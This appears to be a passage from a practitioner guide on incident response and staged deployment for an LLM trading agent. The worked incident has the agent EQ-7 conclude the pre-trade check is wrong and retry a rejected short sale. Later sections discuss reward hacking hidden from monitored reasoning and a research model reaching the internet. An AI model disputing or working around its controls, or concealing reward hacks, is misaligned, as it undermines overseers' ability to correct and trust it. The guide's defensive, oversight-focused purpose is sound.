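| Trader in charge | Second trader | Yes | Examines alerts and cancels orders |
| Risk officer on duty | Another member of the risk staff | Yes | Leads the response at levels 2 and 3 |
| Engineer | Second engineer on call | Yes | Saves records, controls credentials and looks for the fault |
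| Operations analyst | Second analyst | No | Compares the firm's records with the broker's |
| Compliance officer | Another member of the compliance staff | Yes | Decides whom the firm must notify |
| Senior manager | A second senior manager | Yes, and the desk or firm | Leads at level 4 |

The runbook should list a name and phone number for each role and its deputy. One person should not be the deputy for two roles, since both could need cover at once. The risk officer's deputy can't come from the trading desk.

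Five of the six people in these roles can stop the agent without asking anyone, but restarting it takes two signatures, one of them from outside the desk. The rules differ because a needless two-hour pause would delay about six of the agent's 20 daily proposals, while a late stop could leave the firm with positions it never wanted. The firm should also make clear that nobody will be blamed for a pause that proves unnecessary, or staff will hesitate. Stopping an agent that maintains hedges is riskier because it can leave other positions unprotected, so that agent's runbook should name the orders that must stay active after a stop.

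The EU's RTS 6 requires compliance staff either to have access to the kill function or to be able at all times to reach someone who does. Where an exchange offers its own kill function, FIA recommends that firms register in advance the staff who may use it, so any deputy needs to be on that list.

### The order of containment

At level 2 and above, staff contain the incident in five steps:

1. Stop new proposals. The risk officer sets the pre-trade check to reject everything from the agent and cancels any approvals or tokens it has not yet used.
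2. Cancel open orders. The trader does this on the broker's screen, or by another route that does not depend on the agent, and waits for the broker to confirm each cancellation.
3. Revoke credentials. The engineer withdraws the agent's access to order systems, in case it has a route around the check.
4. Save the agent's memory and the logs. The engineer copies them to storage that nobody can overwrite and notes who made the copy and when.
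5. Reconcile with the broker. The operations analyst compares every holding, open order and cash balance.

The agent's program keeps running during the first step because switching it off could erase its working memory before anyone has copied it. Telling the agent to stop is not enough, since a prompt can't guarantee that it will stop placing orders.

Staff cancel the agent's orders before revoking its access because cutting its connection first may remove their means of cancelling. Some exchanges automatically cancel a firm's orders when its connection drops, but this covers only the connection that failed. FIA thinks firms should be free to decline this service because it adds risk in some situations. Customers who trade through a broker's systems typically don't have it and must ask the broker to cancel by hand. However, if credentials have been stolen or the agent is sending orders around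 the check, the engineer should revoke access at once and the trader should phone the broker.

An order can also fill while its cancellation is on the way, so the trader has to wait for confirmation. The firm's limits on the number of messages should never delay a cancellation. FIA gives the same advice for throttles in general.

Saving the evidence comes before reconciling because reconciliation corrects the firm's record of its holdings. If the agent acted on a wrong figure in that record, the correction could overwrite the best evidence of what went wrong.

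Staff who want to see what a faulty agent does next can let it continue in shadow mode, with no route to the market, once the engineer has saved its memory. This makes it fairly easy to avoid a trade-off like the one NIST describes for cyberattacks, where watching the intruder can delay containment and let the damage spread.

### Whether to hold, hedge or sell

An executed breach leaves the firm with an unintended long or short position. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading, and to plan how they will manage positions afterwards. It lets the firm decide whether to hold, hedge or close them.

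Having the kill function automatically sell whatever the agent bought is risky because the sale relies on the firm's record of its positions, which may be what failed. If the record shows 3,000 shares that the firm no longer has, an automatic sale creates a short position. FIA notes that a kill function may let through orders that reduce risk while blocking those that increase it, but a sale of 3,000 shares reduces risk only if the firm holds them. Nobody should place a closing trade until the firm's record of the position matches the broker's.

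An immediate sale can also be expensive. Suppose a larger agent has bought $5 million of a thinly traded share by mistake. The desk estimates that selling at once would cost 1% of the value, or $50,000, because there are few buyers. Spreading the sale over a day would cost 0.2%, or $10,000. The slower sale saves $40,000 on average but exposes the firm to the day's price moves. If the share typically moves by 2% a day and the firm sells at a steady rate, the typical gain or loss from those moves is

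2% × $5 million ÷ √3 ≈ $58,000.

The firm could reasonably choose either. A hedge makes the slower sale more attractive. If half of the variance in the share's returns comes from the market as a whole, selling index futures against the position would reduce the typical swing from $58,000 to about $41,000. The example agent's mandate does not allow this hedge, so a trader would have to place it and reduce it as the sale proceeds. Holding the whole position for five days without selling would raise the typical swing to about $224,000.

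| Situation | Usual choice |
| --- | --- |
| The position is small compared with normal trading in the share | Sell promptly |
| The firm is short, or has sold an uncovered option | Buy back promptly, because the loss may have no limit |
| The position is large and a sale would move the price | Hedge, then sell gradually |
| The firm doesn't yet know its true position, or the market is closed | Hold until that changes |
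| The purchase suits the book and broke only a procedural rule | Hold, if risk staff approve it in writing |

The example agent would nearly always be in the first row. If it raised the Northfield position to $1.14 million, a trader could sell the extra $140,000 of shares in a large company within minutes at little cost.

A decision to hold needs a deadline, such as the next day's close. Without one, a desk with a losing position may keep waiting for the price to recover. If the book belongs to clients, compliance should decide who takes the gain or loss before anyone knows which it will be.

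### A worked incident: three attempts to sell shares the book no longer holds

On Monday afternoon a trader sells the book's 3,000 shares in Eastgate by hand, at $49.80 each. The agent, EQ-7, reads its holdings from a database that records its own trades immediately but a human trader's sales only in the next morning's reconciliation. The pre-trade check uses a separate, live feed from the broker.

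On Tuesday the reconciliation fails. At $50 a share, the agent's proposed sale is worth $150,000, so it is within the limit on order size.

| Time | What happens | Log entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 06:05 | The reconciliation program meets a new column in the broker's file and stops. Its error message goes to a mailbox that nobody watches. | RECON FAILED, holdings not updated |
| 10:02:10 | The agent proposes to sell 3,000 Eastgate shares. The check finds that the book holds none and rejects the order. | REJECT SHORT_SALE, held 0, attempt 1 |
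| 10:02:12 | An alert reaches the trader and the risk officer. The trader opens it. | INCIDENT OPEN, level 1 |
| 10:03:10 | The agent proposes the same sale while the trader is comparing the two records. | REJECT SHORT_SALE, held 0, attempt 2 |
| 10:04:10 | The agent tries again. The check rejects the order and stops accepting the agent's proposals. | REJECT SHORT_SALE, attempt 3; PAUSE EQ-7, level 2 |
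| 10:05 | The risk officer takes over, confirms the pause and finds no unused approvals. | LEAD risk officer, live tokens 0 |
| 10:06 | The trader cancels the agent's only open order, to buy 500 shares in Westmoor. The broker confirms that 200 had already filled. | CANCELLED 300, FILLED 200 |
| 10:08 | The engineer suspends the agent's credentials. | ACCESS SUSPENDED EQ-7 |
| 10:09 | The operations analyst offers to rerun the reconciliation. The risk officer says to wait for the copy. | RECON ON HOLD, copying records |
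| 10:16 | The engineer finishes copying the agent's memory, the database and the logs. | COPY COMPLETE, fingerprint recorded |
| 10:24 | The analyst compares the whole book with the broker's records and finds two differences. | MISMATCH Eastgate 3,000 v 0; cash $149,400 too low |
| 10:27 | The risk officer learns that a second agent, EQ-9, uses the same database, and pauses it. | PAUSE EQ-9, shared data |
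| 10:35 | The compliance officer reviews the facts and records why the firm need not notify anyone outside. | NO EXTERNAL REPORT, reasons attached |
| 10:52 | The engineer has repaired the program. The analyst confirms that every holding and the cash now match. | RECON PASSED |

The 200 Westmoor shares are within the mandate, so they stay in the book. Both mismatches come from Monday's sale, because the database still lists the shares sold and omits the $149,400 they raised.

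The stale record explains the first attempt, but not the other two. The agent's saved notes show that it received the reason code, looked at its own record, found 3,000 shares and concluded that the check was wrong. The engineer tests this on an isolated copy of the agent, with ten runs for each version of the data:

| Data given to the agent | Runs that proposed the sale | Runs that tried again after a rejection |
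| --- | --- | --- |
| Stale holdings, reason code only | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Stale holdings, reason code and the broker's figure of zero | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Correct holdings | 0 of 10 | Not applicable |

So there are two faults. Repairing the reconciliation removes the cause of this sale, but the agent would probably still dispute a rejection the next time its figures differed from the check's. Adding the broker's figure to the rejection message should prevent most of these disputes. The agent does not seem to have been trying to evade the check, since it never changed the order.

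At 11:30 the risk officer and the head of the desk consider a restart. They go through a list:

- The reruns reproduce the fault, and it disappears with correct data.
- The firm's holdings, cash and open orders match the broker's.
- The check rejects a test short sale.
- The engineer has removed the agent's note that the check was wrong, and has found no other note based on it.
- The new rejection message is not yet in use.

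NIST recommends checking backups for problems before restoring from them, and the fourth item applies this to the agent's memory. If the engineer had restored the saved memory unchanged, it would still have contained a written reason for the agent to distrust the check when it resumed work.

Because of the last item, they approve a partial restart. From 11:40 the agent may propose purchases, and the trader must approve each one, but the check still rejects all its sales. EQ-9 resumes in full once its holdings also match. The trader watches EQ-7's proposals for the rest of the day, and the incident stays open until the new message has passed its tests.

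The pause lasted 96 minutes and the incident cost the firm almost nothing. If the check had read the same database as the agent, the sale would have passed every test and, unless the broker stopped it, the firm would have owed 3,000 shares. That would have been a level 3 incident. The trader would have had to buy the shares back, and each $1 rise in the price before then would have cost $3,000.

The review should take place within a week, but other desks that receive the same file from the broker need to know about the problem on Tuesday morning, because they may have it too. NIST says organisations should often share lessons as soon as they find them, even if recovery is still under way.

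The review should concentrate on the three hours and 57 minutes between the failed reconciliation and the first proposal. The error message should have opened an incident at 06:05, before the market opened. If the firm is subject to RTS 6, reconciling once a day was probably also a legal problem, because RTS 6 requires firms to reconcile in real time when brokers or exchanges supply the information in real time. This broker did, and the firm was already using its feed for the pre-trade check. The after-action report should give each repair an owner and a date.

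### Which events the firm must report

A blocked proposal on its own rarely creates a duty to tell anyone outside the firm. The fault behind it might.

| Duty | Blocked proposal | Executed breach | System failure or intrusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the firm's compliance staff (RTS 6) | Yes, as a precaution | Yes | If it may have led to improper trading |
| Report a suspicious order or trade (EU and UK) | Only if staff suspect market abuse | Only if staff suspect market abuse | No |
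| Tell the regulator about a material security breach (RTS 6) | No | No | Yes, for a material breach of security |
| Report a major technology incident (DORA) | No | Only as part of a major incident | If it meets the test for a major incident |
| Report an operational incident (UK, from March 2027) | No | If it appears to meet a threshold | If it appears to meet a threshold |
| Report a violation (FINRA Rule 4530) | Rarely | If the violation is of a reportable kind | Only if it involves such a violation |
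| Notify customers about their data (US Regulation S-P) | No | No | If someone may have accessed sensitive customer data |

RTS 6 requires monitoring staff to report to compliance any trading activity that may break the firm's policies or its legal obligations. Proposals that never left the firm are worth reporting too, even though they are arguably not trading activity, because a report takes a minute and compliance may see a pattern that the desk has missed.

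DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, covers technology failures at financial firms. The test for a major incident is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024). The incident must affect a critical service, which includes any financial service that requires authorisation. In most cases it must also meet at least two thresholds, such as:

- more than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 of them
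- more than 10% of the usual daily number or value of transactions
- a duration of more than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime for a system that supports a critical function
- damage to the firm's reputation, which can be as little as coverage in the media.

None of these depends on whether a bad order reached the market. In the worked incident, the database was wrong from 06:05 until 10:52. The regulation counts partial unavailability to a firm's own staff as downtime, so the incident may well have passed the two-hour threshold. A firm that makes 1,000 trades a day would not meet a second threshold. But a small firm might, if it does nearly all its trading through this agent, at about 20 proposals a day. The 96-minute pause would have delayed about five of those proposals, or 25%. If delayed orders count as affected transactions, the firm might have to report a major incident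 even though every bad order was blocked. The compliance officer's note at 10:35 should show this reasoning and the estimates behind it.

Incidents that are not major on their own count as one major incident if they have the same apparent root cause, occur at least twice within six months and together meet the test. Most firms must check for these every month. If the broker's file caused a second failure in March, the firm would therefore reconsider Tuesday's incident.

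The deadlines are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025). The first notification is due within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm became aware of it. Suppose the firm became aware at 10:05 on Tuesday:

| Firm classifies the incident as major | First notification due |
| --- | --- |
| Tuesday, 15:00 | Tuesday, 19:00 |
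| Wednesday, 09:00 | Wednesday, 10:05 |
| Thursday, 09:00 | Thursday, 13:00 |

In the second row, the 24-hour limit expires before the four-hour one. The third row applies when a firm first recognises an incident as major after the 24 hours have passed. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report within a month of the latest intermediate one. If a deadline falls on a weekend or bank holiday, many firms have until noon on the next working day, but banks and exchanges don't get this extension for the first notification or the intermediate report. The first notification can be short, covering what happened, how the firm found out and why the incident counts as major. The firm can leave the root cause for the final report.

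The FCA's *PS26/2* (2026) introduces UK rules on reporting operational incidents, which apply from 18 March 2027. The duty covers an incident that has actually happened and reasonably appears to meet a threshold, according to *UK Operational Incident and Third-Party Reporting Rules*, a guide by the law firm Sidley. The largest firms must also submit a final report within 30 working days of resolving an incident, according to *UK*, a summary by the law firm HFW. The law firm TLT notes that near misses stay under the FCA's existing Principle 11, which requires firms to be open with the regulator and to disclose anything it would reasonably expect to know. One blocked sale would hardly need disclosing, but a firm whose checks had been off for a week should probably tell the FCA even if nothing went wrong.

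In the United States, FINRA's Rule 4530 requires brokers to report certain violations within 30 calendar days of concluding, or of when they should have concluded, that one occurred. An agent's breach of a private mandate may not violate securities law, so the compliance officer has to consider the two separately. FINRA (2025) also reminds brokers that the amended Regulation S-P requires them to notify people whose sensitive information has probably been accessed without permission. This would matter if an intruder had taken over an agent that could read customer accounts.

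Contracts may require more than these rules do. A client can ask to hear about every near miss, and a broker may require immediate notice of a faulty algorithm. The runbook should list these contractual duties beside the legal deadlines.

### When the model's supplier fails

Most firms rent the language model behind their agent, and the supplier can have an outage, change the model or withdraw it. RTS 6 requires continuity plans to cover the loss of external suppliers. ESMA expects contracts for outsourced algorithms to let the firm suspend trading without the supplier's consent. The firm also needs a way to stop the agent without the supplier's help. The pause at the pre-trade check provides this, because it works even when the model does not respond.

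During an outage, an agent that only buys shares makes no new proposals, but its open orders remain in the market with nothing managing them. An exchange may automatically cancel a firm's orders when the connection drops, but here the connection is still working, so the firm needs its own timer. For the example agent, software could alert the trader after two minutes without a valid response from the model and cancel the agent's open orders after five.

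When the service returns, delayed answers may arrive together. Each proposal includes the timestamp of the data it used, so the check can reject any based on data that is too old.

Switching automatically to a second supplier's model keeps the agent running, but the replacement may interpret the mandate differently and make different mistakes, and nobody has approved it for this book. Unless the firm has already tested the second model in the same role, that model should start in shadow mode while people manage the book. The same caution applies when a supplier changes its model without notice, so the agent's software should record the model version with every answer and pause if the version changes.

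The contract with a supplier should give the firm an emergency contact, notice of changes and access to any records the supplier holds. NIST recommends including important suppliers in incident plans and exercises. A supplier failure can stop every agent in the firm at once. If ten agents use one model, the desk needs enough people to deal with ten sets of open orders, or a tool that cancels them all.

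### Drills

An incident response depends on a chain of people and systems. If the chain has six steps, each with a 95% chance of working the first time, and failures are independent, the chance that all six work the first time is only about 74%. Practicing the response is the easiest way to find the weak steps.

RTS 6 requires firms to test their continuity arrangements every year and to test their contact procedures periodically, including those for outside trading hours. It also requires an annual stress test to check that the kill function and other controls can withstand twice the highest number of messages the firm handled in the previous six months. FINRA lists tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary incident, among the effective practices it has seen at brokers.

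| Drill | How often | What to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phone every person in the runbook, including once at night | Monthly | Who answers, and how quickly |
| Talk through an incident at the table, with the usual leader absent | Quarterly | Whether the deputy knows their authority |
| Plant a stale holding in a test system and run the full response | Twice a year | Time to pause, to confirmed cancellation and to a complete copy of the records |
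| Cut off the model's supplier in a test system | Twice a year | Open orders left after five minutes |

Apart from the yearly minimum, these frequencies are a guess at what a small desk could sustain. The full drill should include at least one surprise, because staff who know the script will usually do well, which doesn't reveal much. The person running it might fill an order during the cancellation, or have someone from operations press the engineer to refresh the database before the copy is finished.

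Testing the kill function in the live market by placing a small order far from the current price and then cancelling it can look like spoofing, because the firm never intends the order to be filled. Using a test system or the exchange's own test environment avoids this problem. If the firm does want a live test, it should use an order that it would be content to see filled, and tell compliance beforehand.

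## How incidents change promotion and withdrawal

After an incident, the firm has to decide whether to let the agent trade again that day and how much freedom to give it over the following months. The second decision will probably be fairer if the firm has already written down what the agent must do to gain each permission and what would make it lose one.

### Five stages for the example agent

The stages below are a suggestion for EQ-7, which proposes about 20 orders a day. A near miss counts as serious if it opens an incident by itself, as an attempted short sale does, and staff have traced it to the agent. Linked attempts at the same order count as one near miss. Routine rejections for order size, which average three a day, have their own alarms and are not counted here.

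| Stage | Entry condition | Approver | Withdrawal trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Historical replay: the agent trades recorded days in a test system | A mandate with no known gaps, and a pre-trade check that rejects every bad test order | Head of the desk | The same serious near miss recurs after a repair |
| 2. Shadow mode | No serious near miss on a fixed set of replayed days, including sharp falls and index changes | Head of the desk and risk officer | A serious near miss, which restarts the count |
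| 3. Human approval of every order | 300 shadow proposals in a row without a serious near miss, and a completed incident drill | A person designated by senior management, if risk staff agree | An executed breach caused by the agent, or a second serious near miss within 1,200 proposals |
| 4. Small limits, without approval of each order | 1,200 proposals at stage 3 with at most one serious near miss | Same as stage 3 | Same as stage 3 |
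| 5. Full mandate | 1,200 proposals at stage 4 with at most one serious near miss | Senior manager, on the written advice of risk staff | Same as stage 3, or the mandate expires |

In RTS 6, the European Commission calls this kind of gradual introduction controlled deployment. Before deploying an algorithm, a firm must limit the number of instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of venues. EQ-7 first reaches the market at stage 3, so the firm must set these limits before then. It might allow ten stocks, one venue, a position of up to $100,000 in any company and 20 orders a day of at most $20,000 each, with no limit price more than 1% above the last trade. EQ-7 could then buy at most $400,000 of stock a day. Twenty orders at the full mandate's order-size cap would total $4 million.

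Stage 4 keeps these limits but removes the trader's approval, and stage 5 widens the limits. Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a new problem. Even at stage 5, the firm could require approval for large orders such as the $190,000 Northfield purchases.

Replay is the cheapest stage and gives the weakest evidence, but a firm shouldn't skip it. RTS 6 requires firms to test for unintended behaviour in an environment separate from their live systems. Shadow mode probably doesn't meet this requirement, because it uses live data feeds and databases.

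Replay can mislead because the model may remember what happened next. Ren and colleagues cite a test in which a model identified COVID-19 as a risk while reading earnings calls from 2019. Instructing the model to ignore later knowledge did not help. In another study they cite, trading agents' Sharpe ratios, which measure return for the risk taken, fell by 51–62% on data from after the models' training.

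This memory could improve an agent's compliance record as well as its profits. If EQ-7 recognises March 2020 and stays in cash, it proposes few orders and has few chances to break a limit. The firm should therefore count the proposals and, where possible, replay days from after the model's training. Ren and colleagues describe an audit which found that the knowledge of 2026 models ended three to six months before the cutoff dates their suppliers gave, so a replay that starts at the supplier's date has some margin.

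### Approval and annual review

Under RTS 6, someone designated by senior management must authorise the deployment or substantial update of an algorithm. RTS 6 doesn't require this person to come from outside the trading desk. But the desk has more to gain from wider limits than risk staff do, so it seems wise to give risk staff a veto over promotion. They should also be able to demote the agent without the desk's consent.

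Firms must also assess their algorithms, controls and approval process each year, and fix any deficiencies they find. ESMA wants them to work through RTS 6 article by article and give reasons for each conclusion. It also wants national regulators to look at how the assessment deals with AI. The incident log can supply much of the evidence, including near misses per 1,000 proposals by cause, overrides, and every promotion and demotion. An annual review is too infrequent to judge an agent whose model may have changed several times, but it can show whether the stages work. If most agents that reach stage 5 drop back within three months, the conditions for entering that stage are too easy.

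US banks have less guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, was issued in April with two other bank regulators. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple rule-based software, so it appears to cover neither an LLM agent nor its pre-trade check. Regulators still expect banks to determine suitable controls for tools outside the guidance through their own risk management. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators plan to request information on AI models, including agentic ones.

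Some of the Federal Reserve's advice is useful for agents anyway. If a bank urgently needs a model it hasn't finished validating, the guidance suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely, much as stages 3 and 4 do. It also mentions the conflict of interest that can arise when a model's builders and validators have different incentives.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose EQ-7 makes *n* proposals without a serious near miss. If its true rate of serious near misses is *p* and the proposals are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing it is the 95% upper bound:

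(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 clean proposals, the firm can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. With one serious near miss, the bound becomes *x*/*n*, where *x* solves

e⁻ˣ(1 + *x*) = 0.05, which gives *x* ≈ 4.74.

| Proposals | Bound with no serious near miss | Bound with one | Time at 20 proposals a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% | 15 trading days |
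| 1,200 | 0.25% | 0.4% | 60 trading days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% | 1,500 trading days |

An agent that makes 40 proposals a day would need a perfect record for 750 trading days, or about three years, to show that it goes wrong less than once in 10,000 proposals. EQ-7 would need six years.

The firm can support a similar claim much sooner about orders that reach the market, because a bad order also has to get past the pre-trade check. Suppose the firm tests the check with a varied set of 300 bad orders, which it could do in an afternoon, and the check rejects them all. The upper bound on the check's failure rate is then about 1%, the same as the bound on EQ-7's rate of bad proposals after 300 clean ones. Multiplying the two bounds puts the rate of bad orders reaching the market below 0.01%, with about 90% confidence because either bound could be wrong. The multiplication is valid only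 if the agent and the check fail independently, and they may well fail together if both use the same stale holdings data.

A promotion rule also has to let good agents through. The table shows an agent's chance of passing a trial of 1,200 proposals under two versions of the rule.

| True rate of serious near misses | Passes if the rule allows none | Passes if the rule allows one |
| --- | --- | --- |
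| 0.1% | 30% | 66% |
| 0.25% | 5% | 20% |
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 1.7% |

Allowing one serious near miss more than doubles a good agent's chance of passing and still stops nearly all agents with a rate of 0.5%. It also lets more agents with a rate of 0.25% pass, and the firm has to decide whether that is acceptable. It may be acceptable at stage 4, because the limits are small.

### When the count should restart

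A clean record applies only to the version of the agent that produced it. Ren and colleagues point out that suppliers update the models they host, so the version in use may not be the one the firm validated. If EQ-7's supplier changes the model every three months, EQ-7 makes about 1,260 proposals with each version. Even a perfect record would then support a bound no lower than 0.24%, so EQ-7 could never reach 0.01% on live proposals alone.

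ESMA defines a material change as one that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance, and lists six types of change that should make a firm consider retesting. The examples and tests here are suggestions for EQ-7.

| ESMA's type of change | Example | Suggested retest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic or decision rules | A new model version or a rewritten prompt | Replay, then shadow mode |
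| Execution behaviour | Permission to use market orders | Replay, then human approval of those orders |
| Scope | Shares outside the S&P 500 | Shadow mode for the new shares only |
| Risk controls | A higher order cap or a new alarm limit | Test orders just above and below the limit |
| External dependencies | A new broker or data feed | The whole path from proposal to broker, in a test system |
| Adaptive capabilities | Training the model on past incidents | Replay, then shadow mode |

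By this definition, a promotion that widens the agent's limits is itself a material change. The firm should test the new limits before it relies on them.

When the supplier releases a new model, the firm can keep the old version trading and run the new one beside it in shadow mode on the same data. Once the new version has made 300 proposals without a serious near miss, it can take over with human approval. This works only while the supplier keeps the old version available.

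ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Notes in an LLM agent's memory can add up in the same way. If EQ-7 writes itself one note each trading day, after three months it will be working from about 60 notes that nobody has approved. Each month, the firm could rerun the stage 1 test days with EQ-7's current memory and compare the results with the originals.

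An agent's record also covers only the market conditions it has faced. Fifteen calm days might include no change in which companies are in the S&P 500, no sharp fall and no data outage. Before each promotion, the firm should list the conditions the agent must have faced and simulate any that are missing.

Proposals are also not fully independent. One bad data file or one false note can affect every proposal in a day, so 300 proposals over 15 days may be closer to 15 observations than to 300. If so, 15 clean days show only that fewer than about 18% of days are bad. To get that figure below 1%, the firm would need about 300 clean days, or 14 months. EQ-7's proposals are probably somewhere between fully independent and fully dependent within each day, and the firm could check the incident log to see whether errors tend to come in groups.

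### Consequences for each cause

What a firm should do about a bad proposal depends mostly on what caused it.

| Cause | Example | Effect on the agent | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent behaviour | EQ-7 has correct holdings and still proposes a short sale | Human approval or shadow mode until the repair passes its tests, and demotion if it meets a withdrawal trigger | Change the prompt, tools or model, then restart the count |
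| Ambiguous mandate | The mandate doesn't say whether Alphabet's two share classes share one limit | No demotion, but no trading in the disputed shares | The mandate's owner rewrites the clause, and risk staff add a test for it |
| Faulty check | The check accepts a $230,000 order | Every agent that relies on the check stops | Repair the check and rerun past orders through it |
| Bad data | The agent's database lists shares that the book has sold | A pause until the records match, but no demotion | Repair the feed and test it with a planted error |
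| Human override | A trader raises a limit without approval | No demotion, but the trader loses the power to change limits | Restore the limit and review the orders it let through |

An incident can have several causes, and each needs its own response. The Eastgate incident involved both bad data and agent behaviour. The partial restart put EQ-7 at stage 3 for purchases and, in effect, at stage 2 for sales. Sales should stay at stage 2 until the new rejection message has passed more tests. The agent tried again in one of ten reruns with the broker's figure, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 39%. More reruns would be easy to do, but they should also use other shares and data faults, since 100 reruns of the Eastgate case would reveal little about other cases.

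An order proposed outside the mandate counts against the agent even if a faulty check lets it through. If EQ-7 proposes a $230,000 order outside its mandate and the check passes it, the firm has to explain both the proposal and the failed check, and stopping the agent doesn't repair the check.

Human decisions can also make an agent's record look better than it is. Suppose the trader at stage 3 refuses 30 of EQ-7's 1,200 proposals because they don't suit a long-term book. The executed orders would look clean only because the trader had stopped those proposals. The firm should judge the proposals as the agent made them and treat the trader's refusals as evidence. However, if risk staff properly authorise repeated exceptions to the same limit, the limit is probably wrong.

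If investigators don't find a cause, the firm should treat the incident as agent behaviour, because the other causes usually leave evidence that someone can check, such as a wrong figure in a database.

### Automatic demotion after a near miss

A simpler rule would demote the agent after any near miss. This rule would work even when the risk officer is away, and wouldn't depend on staff standing up to a profitable desk. An unnecessary demotion would also do little harm, since it mainly delays some orders.

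But if the rule covered every near miss, size rejections alone would trigger it on about 95% of EQ-7's trading days. Limiting the rule to serious near misses helps, but it can still be harsh. Suppose an agent has one serious near miss per 1,000 proposals, needs 60 clean days to reach stage 5 and loses that stage at its next serious near miss. On average, the agent would take 117 trading days to earn the promotion and would then keep it for about 50, so it would spend only 30% of its time at stage 5.

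The rule also demotes an agent for other people's mistakes and for faults in other systems. If a shared data feed failed, the rule could demote ten agents at once and leave one trader to approve 200 orders a day, or one every two minutes. The trader would probably become careless when careful approval mattered most.

Staff may also respond to automatic demotion by reporting fewer incidents. A desk that loses a profitable agent after each near miss has a reason to record bad data as the cause of the agent's errors. It could also ask engineers to make the check trim oversized orders instead of rejecting them. Or it could give the agent a private copy of the check, so that the agent discards bad orders before anyone counts them as proposals. That last change might be an improvement, but the firm should log the discarded orders.

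Missing reports weaken the statistics. If staff record only a fraction *r* of serious near misses, the bound for a clean record of *n* proposals becomes 3/(*r* × *n*). For 300 apparently clean proposals, the bound is 1% if staff record every serious near miss, 2% if they record half and 5% if they record one in five.

A better rule is to pause the agent automatically and make the demotion depend on the cause. Risk staff would have five trading days to find the cause, and during that time the agent could trade only with human approval. If they found no cause, the agent would drop a stage. This keeps most of the speed of automatic demotion, and the deadline stops the desk from delaying the decision indefinitely.

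The firm can also make near misses harder to hide. The check should send its reason codes straight to a log that the desk can't edit. Risk staff should sign off any change to a recorded cause from agent behaviour to something else, and the annual review should count these changes. The firm can test the log by planting 30 faulty proposals. If all 30 appear, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% go missing. Staff who report a problem should not lose pay or status for it, and concealing a near miss should have worse consequences for the desk than the near miss itself would have had.

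### Training the agent on incident records

A firm with hundreds of incident records may want to use them to train its agent. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows one way this can go wrong. It describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that applied training pressure to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers to discourage reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

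Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. Hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled:

1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1.

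In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions. This was only one small run, and it did not involve trading. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the penalty reached the reasoning by accident and that Google does not normally penalise what a model writes there.

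An incident record contains both the proposed order and the reasoning that led to it. Suppose EQ-7 writes "this exceeds the cap, but the check may not notice" and then proposes a $230,000 order. Penalising the order in training might teach the agent to respect the cap. The firm should leave the agent's reasoning out of the training score, however, because penalising it might teach the agent to stop writing such sentences, and investigators would lose a useful warning.

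An agent trained on the check's verdicts learns to satisfy the check, and not necessarily the mandate. It could learn to propose $199,000 orders that pass the check but don't suit a long-term book. The firm should also keep some incidents out of the training data to use as tests, because good results on incidents the agent has already seen are weak evidence of how it will handle new ones.

A firm can create a similar pressure without any training. If the desk tries five prompts and keeps the one that produces the fewest alarming explanations, it may have picked the version of the agent that discloses the least. The desk should instead compare the versions by the orders they propose.

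### OpenAI's staged reviews and 35-second halt

AI companies have begun to use stages for their own models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers research, use inside the company and release to outside users. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. Each of these stages widens the group of people the model can affect, whereas EQ-7's stages increase the amount of money it can spend.

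OpenAI had also temporarily withdrawn permissions after a research model gained limited internet access. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, so one model's incident stopped others too. This resembles the response to a faulty check, since the models presumably relied on similar containment.

OpenAI can now stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A job also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

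Whether 35 seconds is fast enough for a trading firm depends on the agent. At its average rates, Knight's system would have made about 52,500 executions and lost almost $6 million in that time. A system that fast needs limits that take effect before anyone orders it to stop. EQ-7 makes a proposal about every 20 minutes, so 35 seconds would usually be enough. The 35 seconds don't include the time people need to notice a problem and decide to stop the agent, which took up most of Knight's 45 minutes.

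OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. By that standard, an agent would need current evidence to keep a permission as well as to gain one. EQ-7's mandate expires on 31 December, so the agent could return to shadow mode that day unless the senior manager renews its permission based on the version then in use.
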